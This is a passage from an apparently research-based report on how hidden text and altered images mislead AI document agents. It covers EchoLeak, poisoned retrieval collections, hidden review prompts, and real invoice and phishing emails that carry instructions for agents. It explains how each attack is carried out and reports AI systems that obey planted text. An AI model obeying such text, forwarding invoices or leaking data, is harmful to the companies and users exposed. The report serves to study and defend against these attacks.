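| Median filter | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Watermark removal | 0% | 100% |

A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it, stopped the targeted attack almost completely, but only by damaging the text so badly that the model could no longer read it. Removing the watermark also damaged the text, because it removed parts of the letters underneath. The gentler treatments left the text readable, but most of the attacks that had worked on untreated images still worked.

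Even the destructive filters might be useful for testing a second copy of the page. If light filtering changes the account number the machine reads, a person could check it. But these attackers hadn't prepared for any of the filters. Someone who knew which filter a company used could allow for it, as Song and Shmatikov did with scanning.

Developers can also train models on text that people can read but models tend to misread. *ArmorOCR* (2026) does this and reports better results on several test collections without much loss on ordinary pages. Its own collection has 383 images. A better score on a fixed set of images doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker who designs new images to fool it.

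### Mistakes without an attacker

Models also misread pictures that nobody has altered to deceive them, so a wrong reading is not in itself evidence of an attack. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Many of the questions were about pictures, none of them altered to deceive a model. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often about an object's position or direction (31% of all wrong answers) or the number of objects (23%).

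The 73% is a share of the mistakes, not the rate at which models misread pictures. The Google researchers also chose questions that at least one model got wrong, so models should do better on typical invoices. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer each of four similar questions correctly on all four tries.

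Many of the mistakes were small, with the answer off by one or a single element wrong in 40% of the cases the researchers examined. A mistake of that size in an account number could look just like tampering. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort improved its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only three on visual ones. More reasoning about a blurry digit is therefore unlikely to be a good substitute for a better image.

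*HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, including some about reading text. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tested 18 models on damaged pictures and found that the models that did best on clean pictures weren't necessarily the most robust. Performance dropped much more on charts and tables than on ordinary document pages, which is a concern for invoices because the amounts are usually in a table.

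Unlike a targeted attack, an accidental wrong digit rarely sends money to a criminal's account. Many account numbers also contain check digits, which are calculated from the other digits and catch most accidental errors. They won't catch a targeted attack, because the criminal's account number is valid.

### Reading with two different systems

A company can have two systems read the same page and compare the payee, the account number and the total. An attack then succeeds only if both return the same false details. In Chen and Xu's test, the second program read the attacker's text at most 20% of the time, so comparing the two readings would have stopped at least 80% of the attacks. Song and Shmatikov's altered images didn't work on a second program at all.

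Han and colleagues' results suggest that two models from different companies may fail together if they have the same type of vision component. Combining a vision-language model with a conventional OCR program is probably safer. This combination could also expose some written instructions, because a conventional OCR program transcribes them without following them. If an instruction makes the agent report a false account number, the OCR program should still return the one on the page. But an instruction to do something else, such as forward an email, could leave the two readings identical.

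These results come from images designed to fool one system. An adaptive attacker who knew both systems could try to fool them together, and Pintore and colleagues suggest attacks on several models at once for future research. Until someone measures how well a particular pair resists such attacks, a company should treat the comparison as protection against accidents and less informed attackers.

The comparison also creates false alarms. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month and each system misreads one of the three details on 1% of them. If the mistakes are independent, the two systems will disagree on about 200 invoices, on top of the 1,990 exceptions staff already handle. Both systems will make a mistake on about one invoice.

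Real mistakes probably aren't independent. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into sets of four similar ones and found that different models tended to fail on the same question in a set. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. If both systems have trouble with the same smudged 4, both may read it as a 9, and the invoice will pass without an alert.

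## How can text inside a document take control of an agent?

Prompt injection is possible because the model receives the document mixed in with everything else it has to read. It can work even when the agent reads every character correctly, so better OCR and sharper images don't help.

### One sequence with several authors

An agent handling the $4,800 invoice gets text from at least three places. The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, has written standing instructions, such as which payments need approval. A user asks the agent to process the day's invoices. The rest comes from whoever sent the email and its attachment. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, write the model's input as

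X = s ‖ q ‖ T,

where s is the operator's instructions, q is the user's request, T is the text extracted from the document, and ‖ joins each piece to the next. The model's output depends on the whole of X, including the part that a stranger wrote.

Software usually marks where each part of the sequence begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions more weight than a document's text. One such training method, from OpenAI researchers, dates to April 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). This training makes a model more likely to put the operator's instructions first, but nothing in the sequence enforces that ranking.

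Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text that someone typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, because they receive instructions and data together as text.

Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every request in a document, because people often want an agent to fill in a form according to its notes or follow the steps in a manual, and an invoice is a request for money. The agent has to judge which requests are part of the job it was given, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

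### Where the idea came from

According to Rijo, the company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022. The data scientist Riley Goodside made it widely known that September, and the programmer Simon Willison named it. In these early cases, the attacker typed the instruction directly into the model.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the attacker could be someone other than the user. They planted instructions in material that an application would later retrieve for an innocent user, and called this indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4. They compared processing untrusted text to running an untrusted program, and predicted data theft, biased summaries and malicious emails that assistants would pass on to each other.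 They showed that these attacks were possible but didn't measure how often they would happen.

An injection in the $4,800 invoice could change an answer, for example by making the agent's summary leave out the new bank details. It could change a verdict, so that the agent rates the invoice as low-risk. It could also cause an unauthorised action, such as emailing the company's supplier list to a stranger. In straight-through processing, an "approve" verdict releases the money, so the attacker may not need to make the agent do anything unusual.

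### The sixth algebra problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) reports an experiment in which two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, prepared a worked answer sheet for an algebra quiz. The printed quiz had five problems and an optional challenge. In one version, the PDF's extracted text also contained a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation that was invisible on the page. Both assistants solved it. When they received the unaltered quiz, neither added a sixth answer.

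The altered file also contained hidden requests explicitly addressed to an AI. One asked it to identify its provider and version, another involved a cryptographic signature, and a third borrowed from the film *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly complied. Codex wrote that it was treating notes directed at AI as part of the document, not as instructions, but it still solved the extra problem.

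The assistants seem to have rejected text that looked like an attack but accepted additions that looked like part of the assignment. Because the user had asked for answers to the quiz, anyone who could add to the quiz could give the assistants more work. The equivalent on an invoice might be an extra charge that only the agent can read.

It's debatable whether this was a failure. Claude said on the answer sheet that the sixth problem wasn't on the printed page and that it had included the problem for completeness, so a teacher reading the sheet would have found out. An agent working without review might leave the same remark in a log that nobody reads. Howard ran each assistant once on each version, without controlling how it processed the PDF, so these four answer sheets show that the behaviour happens but not how often.

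### Hidden requests for praise

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to review papers before accepting them. Some reviewers upload the PDF to a chatbot and copy out its opinion, often against the rules. An author who suspects this can address the chatbot in text that the reviewer won't see.

*Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea of hiding instructions to AI reviewers in papers to a social media post by Jonathan Lorraine in November 2024 and a paper by Rui Ye and colleagues the following month, both meant to expose the weakness. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, Nikkei Asia reporters found hidden requests for a positive review in 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal review) in mid-2025. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure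 favourable reviews* adds that the authors came from 14 universities in eight countries. It also reports that some researchers defended the practice as a countermeasure against reviewers who rely on AI, a doubtful defence because the author benefits whenever the request works.

The requests found in real preprints may not have worked very well. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, added one of these requests to two papers that a conference had rejected. They had GPT-4o review each paper five times with the request and five times without it. One paper's average score went from 8.3 out of 10 without the request to 8.7 with it, and the other's stayed at 8. Every review still listed weaknesses. GPT-4o scored both papers so highly without the request that there was little room for the request to raise their scores.

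Collu and colleagues then wrote stronger instructions of their own. In tests on 26 rejected papers, these generally succeeded against two OpenAI models. Against models from Google and Anthropic, success depended much more on how well the instruction suited the model.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, also found that models tend to review papers favorably, in a larger sample of 1,000 reviews of papers from ICLR 2024, a leading AI conference. Simple hidden instructions could raise the acceptance rate to 100%. But many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without them, so an attack could raise those models' acceptance rates by less than five percentage points.

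Other tests found weak effects or none. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, added a hidden request to 1,441 papers. The average score rose by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21, and the topics the reviews raised hardly changed. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, cites earlier work in which hidden text raised scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own informal test, hidden requests had no effect when the user explicitly asked the chatbot for critical comments. Gharami and colleagues report favourable reviews for 20 altered papers but give no scores for the same papers without the hidden text, so we can't tell from their test how much difference the hidden text made.

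*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader test by several of the researchers behind the 0.35-point result, had 12 models review 898 papers from three conferences, with and without one hidden instruction. The analysis covers papers that a model scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction. The table shows how many of those papers scored higher with it, for six of the models.

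| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.8% | 46.2% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |

The effect on GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be even smaller than it looks, because this measure counts any increase in score, and a model can score the same paper slightly differently on a second reading. GPT-5.4 raised no more than 5% of its low-scoring papers to 8 or above at any of the conferences, while Gemini 3 Flash raised 63% to 69%.

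Age alone doesn't explain the difference between models, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out in May 2026, two months after GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash was also the more generous reviewer. It scored about 87% of the unaltered ICLR 2025 papers at 8 or higher, so its 74.3% figure applies only to the remaining 13% or so.

The earlier results conflict partly because they measure different things. A generous model would otherwise give few papers low scores, so an average over all papers hides a large effect on those few. Measuring the effect as a share of the low-scoring papers reveals it. The wording of the instruction also matters. When Li and colleagues varied it on Gemini 3 Flash, the most effective wording almost completely controlled the result, and others had much less effect. One failed request for praise is therefore weak evidence that a differently worded one will fail.

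Collu and colleagues report that leading conferences had accepted some of the preprints with hidden requests, but people still made those decisions, so the acceptances don't show that the hidden text helped. An agent that scores loan applications or insurance claims does a similar job to the chatbot in these tests, but there may be no person reviewing its scores.

### Conferences that hid text of their own

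The organisers of ICML 2026, another leading AI conference, used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who broke a ban on using AI. The ban applied to some of the reviewers, all of whom had agreed to it. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper that told an AI model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

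They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives

170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

possible pairs. A reviewer was therefore very unlikely to use the right pair by chance. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

They caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. Many of the reviewers had also submitted papers, and ICML rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of all submissions.

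This is strong evidence that models followed hidden text in ordinary use, since real reviewers had chosen the chatbots themselves. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time. However, adding two harmless phrases to a review is a much smaller request than changing its verdict. The 795 reviews also don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used AI and removed the phrases, or used a model that didn't follow the instruction.

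NeurIPS, which also bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, used hidden prompts to catch AI peer reviews in 2026, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer as saying that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Nihar Shah, who led the similar effort at ICML, said that researchers there had given it "overwhelming support".

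Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word, and doing so made some of the hidden text visible. He at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had put the text there, but changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper. Another researcher, Sara Atito, found the same text in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own. A company that finds a hidden instruction in a file should therefore be slow to accuse the sender, because someone else may have added it.

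### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Microsoft office software. By sending one email, an attacker could have made Copilot collect private information and send it out of the company. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes EchoLeak as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything.

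According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question on a subject mentioned in the attacker's email. Copilot searched for relevant material, found the email and followed the instructions in it. The victim didn't have to open the email for the attack to work.

The attacker didn't need the victim's password because Copilot already had permission to read whatever the victim could, potentially including internal emails, spreadsheets and chats. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) attributes the flaw to Copilot's combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send information out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Each of these is useful by itself, and an assistant that couldn't read incoming email would be of little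 use in an office.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May, Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* dates the final fix to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

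The repair closed one route, but Gruss argues that the underlying fault is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He says a lasting fix would require redesigning the models or the applications around them. He sells security for AI agents, but later events support him. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which researchers reported in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed in early August. A malicious email could make the tool search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker. Because the request went out from OpenAI's servers, a company monitoring its own computers might not have noticed it. In March 2026, Microsoft's Copilot had another flaw of the same general type, which STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists with a severity of 7.1 and no known exploitation. Unlike EchoLeak, it required some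 action by the user.

### Documents that wait for a question

The EchoLeak email could sit in one person's mailbox until a question retrieved it. A document in a shared collection can affect anyone whose question retrieves it.

Many companies connect a model to their policies, contracts and past correspondence through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software splits the documents into passages, ranks them by apparent relevance to a user's question, and gives the top few to the model along with the question. An outsider may be able to add to the collection through normal channels, such as a support ticket or a product review. As *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out, a single planted document can then affect every user whose question retrieves it. A filter that checks only what users type would miss the attack, because their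 questions are innocent.

The planted text may contain an instruction or just a false statement, such as a made-up policy on changing suppliers' bank details. In either case, the expected number of affected answers is

n × r × c,

where n is the number of relevant questions, r is the share of them that retrieve the planted text, and c is the share of those in which the model does what the attacker wants. Suppose employees ask 500 questions a month about changing bank details. If r is 40% and c is 5%, the document spoils ten answers a month until someone removes it. The $4,800 invoice, by comparison, gets one chance.

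If an attacker is careless, r, the chance that the malicious text is retrieved, may be close to zero. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested malicious text on 11 standard collections. Searches for ordinary questions never returned the text unless the researchers had tailored it to the question, because genuine documents were always more relevant. Tailored text was retrieved close to 100% of the time, at a cost of as little as 21 cents per question.

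Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how much the attacker needs to know. They used 623 questions and two collections, one of 5,183 scientific documents and one of 3,633 medical ones. For each question they planted five documents, which made up 0.10% to 0.14% of the collection. When the attacker knew the full question, at least one planted document reached the top ten results for 82% to 100% of questions, depending on the collection and the search method.

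An attacker often needed to know only part of the question. On 162 longer questions, an attacker who knew two random keywords got a document into the top ten 39.5% of the time, and one who knew four did so 89.5% of the time. Attackers can presumably guess that much of an employee's question about a routine matter. But these collections were small. Chang and colleagues, who had one collection of 8.8 million documents, had much less success when they simply repeated the question in the planted text.

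Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval, so their results don't measure c. The planted text also has to remain effective after the software splits it into passages and, in many systems, ranks the results a second time. According to *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026), most earlier research overlooked this. Chang and colleagues tested a complete attack, in which a user asked a group of agents built on GPT-4o to summarise emails on a common topic. In about 80% of trials, one planted email made the agents send out the secret keys used to log in to other computers. GPT-4o is now an old model, and these agents could run code, which many document agents don't need to do.

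An agent may also search several times during one task, and *SoK* (2026) notes that each search is another chance to retrieve planted text. Deleting the document keeps it from being retrieved again but doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

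## Are hidden instructions being used outside the laboratory?

Criminals have put hidden instructions for AI systems in real emails and web pages, but there is very little public evidence of agents obeying them. An attempt requires only a malicious message or page. It succeeds in hijacking an agent only if the agent reads the instructions and follows them. The victim loses money only if the agent also has enough access to cause harm and nobody stops the payment in time.

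### The $88,000 invoice

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security, the email security firm that examined the fake ServiceNow invoices, saw a new kind of invoice fraud. The firm posted about it on 26 October, according to its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*. Trent (2026) describes the campaign in detail in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*.

Most of the emails went to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. The emails contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as the chief executive or a co-founder of the recipient's own company, and an invented email thread made the purchase look as if it had already been discussed. A 10% discount that was about to expire gave the controller a reason to pay quickly.

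All of this is ordinary invoice fraud. The new part was an instruction for any AI agent that read the email to forward it, with the PDF unchanged, to an accounts payable address at the same company. The attacker used the email's formatting to keep the instruction from appearing on screen, and also wrote it in Unicode tag characters, which most programs don't display. Software that receives the raw text can still decode them.

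An agent that would refuse to send money to a stranger might still forward an invoice to payables, which is a much smaller request than paying it. But the invoice would then reach payables from the financial controller's mailbox. A rule against sending company data to outsiders wouldn't stop the email, because the payables address was internal. Trent points out that the email could also start an automated intake process, in which case no clerk would have to see it before the usual checks.

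The attacker seems to have researched the targets, since the forwarding address included a variation on the controller's username. But the attacker still had to guess a mailbox name, because as Trent describes the address, the email would presumably arrive only if the company had a mailbox with that name.

When Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text and some included it in their summaries. Others identified it as an injection and recommended reporting the message. Trent doesn't name the models or say whether any of them could forward email during the test, so these results don't show what a working payables agent would have done. The account is good evidence that a criminal tried to use payables agents, but it identifies no agent that complied and no company that lost money.

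### Barracuda's email for two readers

Two weeks earlier, on 7 October, the security firm Barracuda had described another email aimed at both a person and an AI assistant. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), it looked like internal correspondence from a public-sector organisation, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. The part aimed at the person was a password-protected attachment with the password given in the message, an old way of keeping security software from inspecting a file.

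Barracuda analysed one campaign in which an email contained hidden text meant for an assistant that summarises the inbox. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as genuine or urgent and direct the recipient back to it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who distrusts emails about new bank accounts may be less suspicious of a to-do list from the company's own software. The agent doesn't need to be able to make payments, because the employee makes them. Mascellino presents the email as a real-world example but gives no date, victim or outcome.

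### Text that asks for a favourable verdict

Some senders want only a favourable judgement from the AI. The researchers who hid requests for praise in their preprints were doing this, and job applicants can do the same when a recruiter uses software to sort applications. Barracuda's examples include a résumé with hidden text telling an AI screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. The example doesn't show how many applicants try this or whether it gets them interviews.

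Criminals also benefit from a favourable verdict, because their emails have to get past security scanners, some of which now use language models. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email of 6 September 2025 that posed as an invoice from Booking.com. It contained hidden instructions telling a language model to classify the message as harmless, mixed in with irrelevant comments in several languages. StrongestLayer, the firm that reported the email, thought the comments were probably meant to confuse scanners that check a message's language.

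A later example is harder to interpret. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) of Sublime examined emails designed to steal passwords through a fake link to a shared document. The emails also contained text, placed after a long blank space below the link, that posed as information from the user's web browser, as an AI assistant might receive it. Scholten and Filar think this text was meant to distract an AI scanner from the link, but they suggest that part of it could also have been a tracking code or a marker for the criminals' own website. Sublime's scanner still flagged the emails.

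The same doubt arises in TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*. The researcher who found the email it describes thought it strongly suggested prompt injection, but said it might instead be meaningless filler or a false trail. Because senders don't state their purpose, even a count of attempts depends partly on guesses about their intent.

### Newsletters and romance novels

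The type of email that Sublime sees most often contains no hidden instructions. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott, also of Sublime, described a fake demand to renew cloud storage in which the criminals had hidden text copied from a genuine Adidas newsletter. Another email, about health insurance, contained a hidden passage from a romance novel. Enough harmless text may make a malicious message look harmless to a scanner that judges messages by their overall wording.

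The text contains no instructions for the model, so it isn't prompt injection by the usual definition, although Sublime calls it that. It works more like the pixel changes that make OCR misread a digit.

Sublime Security uses "direct" for text meant to make an agent act and "indirect" for hidden text meant to mislead a security system. In the usual sense, any injected instruction in an email is indirect. Comparing Sublime's "indirect" cases with another firm's would therefore mostly mean comparing padding meant to mislead security systems with commands meant for agents.

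Bertiger and Wescott wrote that the attacks that make headlines, in which an attacker uses text to order a model to do something forbidden, were under 1% of the prompt injection they saw. They described attacks on agents that manage mailboxes as mostly "proof of concept" and didn't expect to see many until such agents became normal. A month later, Scholten and Filar wrote that almost all of the prompt injection Sublime had found in real use still consisted of attempts to mislead security tools.

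Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of the padding tactic in the week of the interview. If 40 a week is typical and the 1% applies to roughly the same emails, Sublime would see fewer than one command-style attack every two weeks. This estimate is rough and covers only one firm's customers, and a single case may go to thousands of people. Wescott said "We did not see it work" about the padding, though he could imagine a situation in which it would.

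The October invoice is the kind of attack that Bertiger and Wescott considered rare in May. One campaign in five months is still rare, but attacks on mailbox agents are no longer confined to demonstrations.

### A million emails a day, and no instructions

The largest reported use of invisible characters was unrelated to controlling AI. Microsoft (2026) built a search for Unicode tag characters in email because researchers had shown that attackers could use them to hide instructions. The first version of the search kept flagging harmless messages that contained the flags of England, Scotland or Wales, because those three emojis use tag characters. After Microsoft excluded these flags, most of the remaining matches came from security software, mailbox providers and researchers testing the technique.

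The search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. About 96% of the matches belonged to a phishing campaign that offered business loans and credit lines. The campaign almost stopped at weekends.

Microsoft examined a sample and found no hidden instructions. The criminals had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that a filter searching for the word might miss it while the recipient still saw it as normal. Spammers have split words with other invisible characters for years. Microsoft thinks this set of characters became well known through research on AI, so the research may have helped criminals who target people.

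A company that counted every message with tag characters as an attack on AI would have reported over a million attacks for 9 February, although the true number may have been close to zero.

It isn't clear that the invisible characters helped the criminals much, either. Over 99% of the messages triggered protections in Microsoft's email security that didn't depend on spotting the characters, such as checks on the sender and the links. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service the criminals used to send the emails, said that its filters classified them the same way with or without the characters. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%, and the heavy use of the characters ended after 15 May. The wider campaign began before the criminals started using the characters and continued after they stopped.

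### Searches of the web

An agent that looks up a supplier's website may find instructions there too. Several organisations searched for web pages containing such instructions in 2026, but they counted different things.

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month and that Google concentrated on static sites, including blogs, forums and comment sections. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers searched for known injection patterns, then used the model Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. There were many false positives because most matches were educational, such as articles that quoted an attack to explain it.

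The real injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to influence search results and helpful guidance, as well as some malicious attacks. A site owner who hides an instruction for AI agents to leave uses the same technique as a thief, but for a purpose many people would consider fair. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, similarly describes a growing tension between AI-driven automation and the websites it uses. Counting every hidden instruction as malicious would therefore overstate the amount of crime.

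Only a small number of the injections Google found tried to make an AI send out data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale", where "this research" means the more advanced attacks that security researchers had published in 2025. This is the best evidence against the claim that the web is already full of dangerous traps for agents. But Google left out social media, and it searched for known patterns, which will miss new ones. The archive also has no private emails or invoices, so the result is weak evidence about what arrives in a payables mailbox.

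Forcepoint, the security firm behind the fake September email, searched for live attacks and found ten on websites in April 2026, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents*. One tried to make an agent delete files, one to make it send $5,000 through PayPal, and one to make it reveal a secret key for another service. These aims are serious, but because Forcepoint was looking for attacks, the ten cases can't show what share of web pages are dangerous, and they don't show that any agent paid the $5,000.

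Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade AI-based ad review software to approve it. Unit 42 called this the first such attempt it had observed. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the report, dated 3 March 2026, documented 22 distinct techniques. That count measures the variety of attacks, not how many pages used them or how often they succeeded.

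Zscaler, another security company, described two campaigns in which attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One site posed as software documentation and contained a payment scam, while the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Documentation is a good disguise because agents already look there for instructions on how to use software.

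The most direct claim of a loss also concerns these campaigns. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, says they resulted in financial losses. The claim appears in a summary marked as AI-generated, which names no victim and gives no amount. It may be true, but it is weak evidence that an agent has paid a thief.

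### Tools for sale

Criminals are also selling software for these attacks. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that hide instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. Proofpoint, which sells email security, described what criminals advertised and tested but did not count attacks or victims.

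In one example, the tool had added an instruction for an agent to send out spreadsheets to an ordinary-looking non-disclosure agreement. VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many security scanners, found nothing wrong with it, which isn't surprising because the file contained no malicious program. But Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the instruction, given where the tool had put it in the file, so some buyers may be paying $150 a month for something that doesn't work.

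The calendar tool may be a greater concern, because an invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it. The attacker's text takes the place of the meeting's agenda. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read that text even if nobody has opened the invitation.

Proofpoint called these methods experimental and had not yet seen criminals use hidden text regularly or at large scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) said in November that Proofpoint had not established that the attacks were being widely exploited. The advertisements show that some criminals expect a market, but they aren't evidence of any sales.

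### Why there are so few confirmed victims

Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection so far. Companies that sell email security, as Darktrace does, have a commercial reason to publicise successful attacks, so the shortage of examples in their reports is probably some evidence that such attacks are still rare.

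Proofpoint's explanation is that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. The FBI's figures for business email compromise show how profitable that deception is. Bertiger and Wescott suggest another explanation, that developers who build agents on language models know about prompt injection and defend against it from the start.

Proofpoint's argument is weaker when the hidden text is added to an email that could also deceive a person. The October criminals wrote a normal fraudulent email for the controller and added a sentence for the agent, which took almost no effort and gave the fraud a second way to succeed. But the added sentence could also keep the email from reaching the controller. Ordinary emails rarely contain tag characters, and Sublime used both the characters and the hidden instruction as signs of an attack.

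Models do not reliably resist hidden instructions, as the ICML reviews and EchoLeak showed, and successful hijacks may be hard to detect. Sublime, Barracuda and Proofpoint mostly examine emails, not what a customer's agent does after reading one. The victim may not recognise the attack either. If an agent had obeyed the October email, the company's records would show a financial controller forwarding an invoice to accounts payable.

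## Do filters and trained resistance hold when the attacker adapts?

An attacker whose hidden instruction fails can reword it and send another email. Many tests of defences don't account for this, because they run a fixed list of known attacks and report how many got through. When researchers let the attacker see the result and try again, most of the defences that had blocked nearly every attack on a fixed list failed almost every time. A few newer defences have done better, and the best models are now much harder to deceive than those of a year ago.

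### Where a defence can act

Suppose the $4,800 invoice includes a line telling any AI agent to treat the new bank account as verified. An injection classifier would check the invoice before the agent reads it. The classifier is usually a small language model trained on ordinary text and known injections. It scores each document, and software blocks any that score above a cut-off. A company can add a classifier without changing its agent. But the classifier often receives the document without the task, and a request to update a supplier's bank details looks much the same whether a thief or the supplier wrote it.

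Marking lets the invoice through but labels it. The software puts special characters around the outside text and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. A related method repeats the user's request after the document, so the model reads it last. Both methods depend on the model following the company's instruction over the attacker's, which is what the attacker is trying to prevent.

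Training the model to put the operator's instructions first also helps. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that training Gemini on injections significantly improved its ability to ignore them without much effect on its performance on normal tasks, but added that no model is completely immune.

Another option is to clean whatever the agent's tools return. A second model rewrites the invoice's text without anything that looks like an instruction to the agent, and the agent receives only the rewritten version. The second model doesn't need access to email or payments, so deceiving it does no harm unless the instruction also reaches the agent.

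Unlike filters for hidden text in PDFs, these defences can also work on an instruction in plain view.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates protection

Designers have often tuned a defence on attacks like those on the list, but a criminal can choose others. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* likewise says of the company's own testing that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

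*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2025, showed that an agent that resists most existing attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones. NIST used AgentDojo, a popular set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injections in the information that the agent's tools return. Against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest of the testers' new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but both tests used the same one, so the 11% rate was low mostly because the attacks were old.

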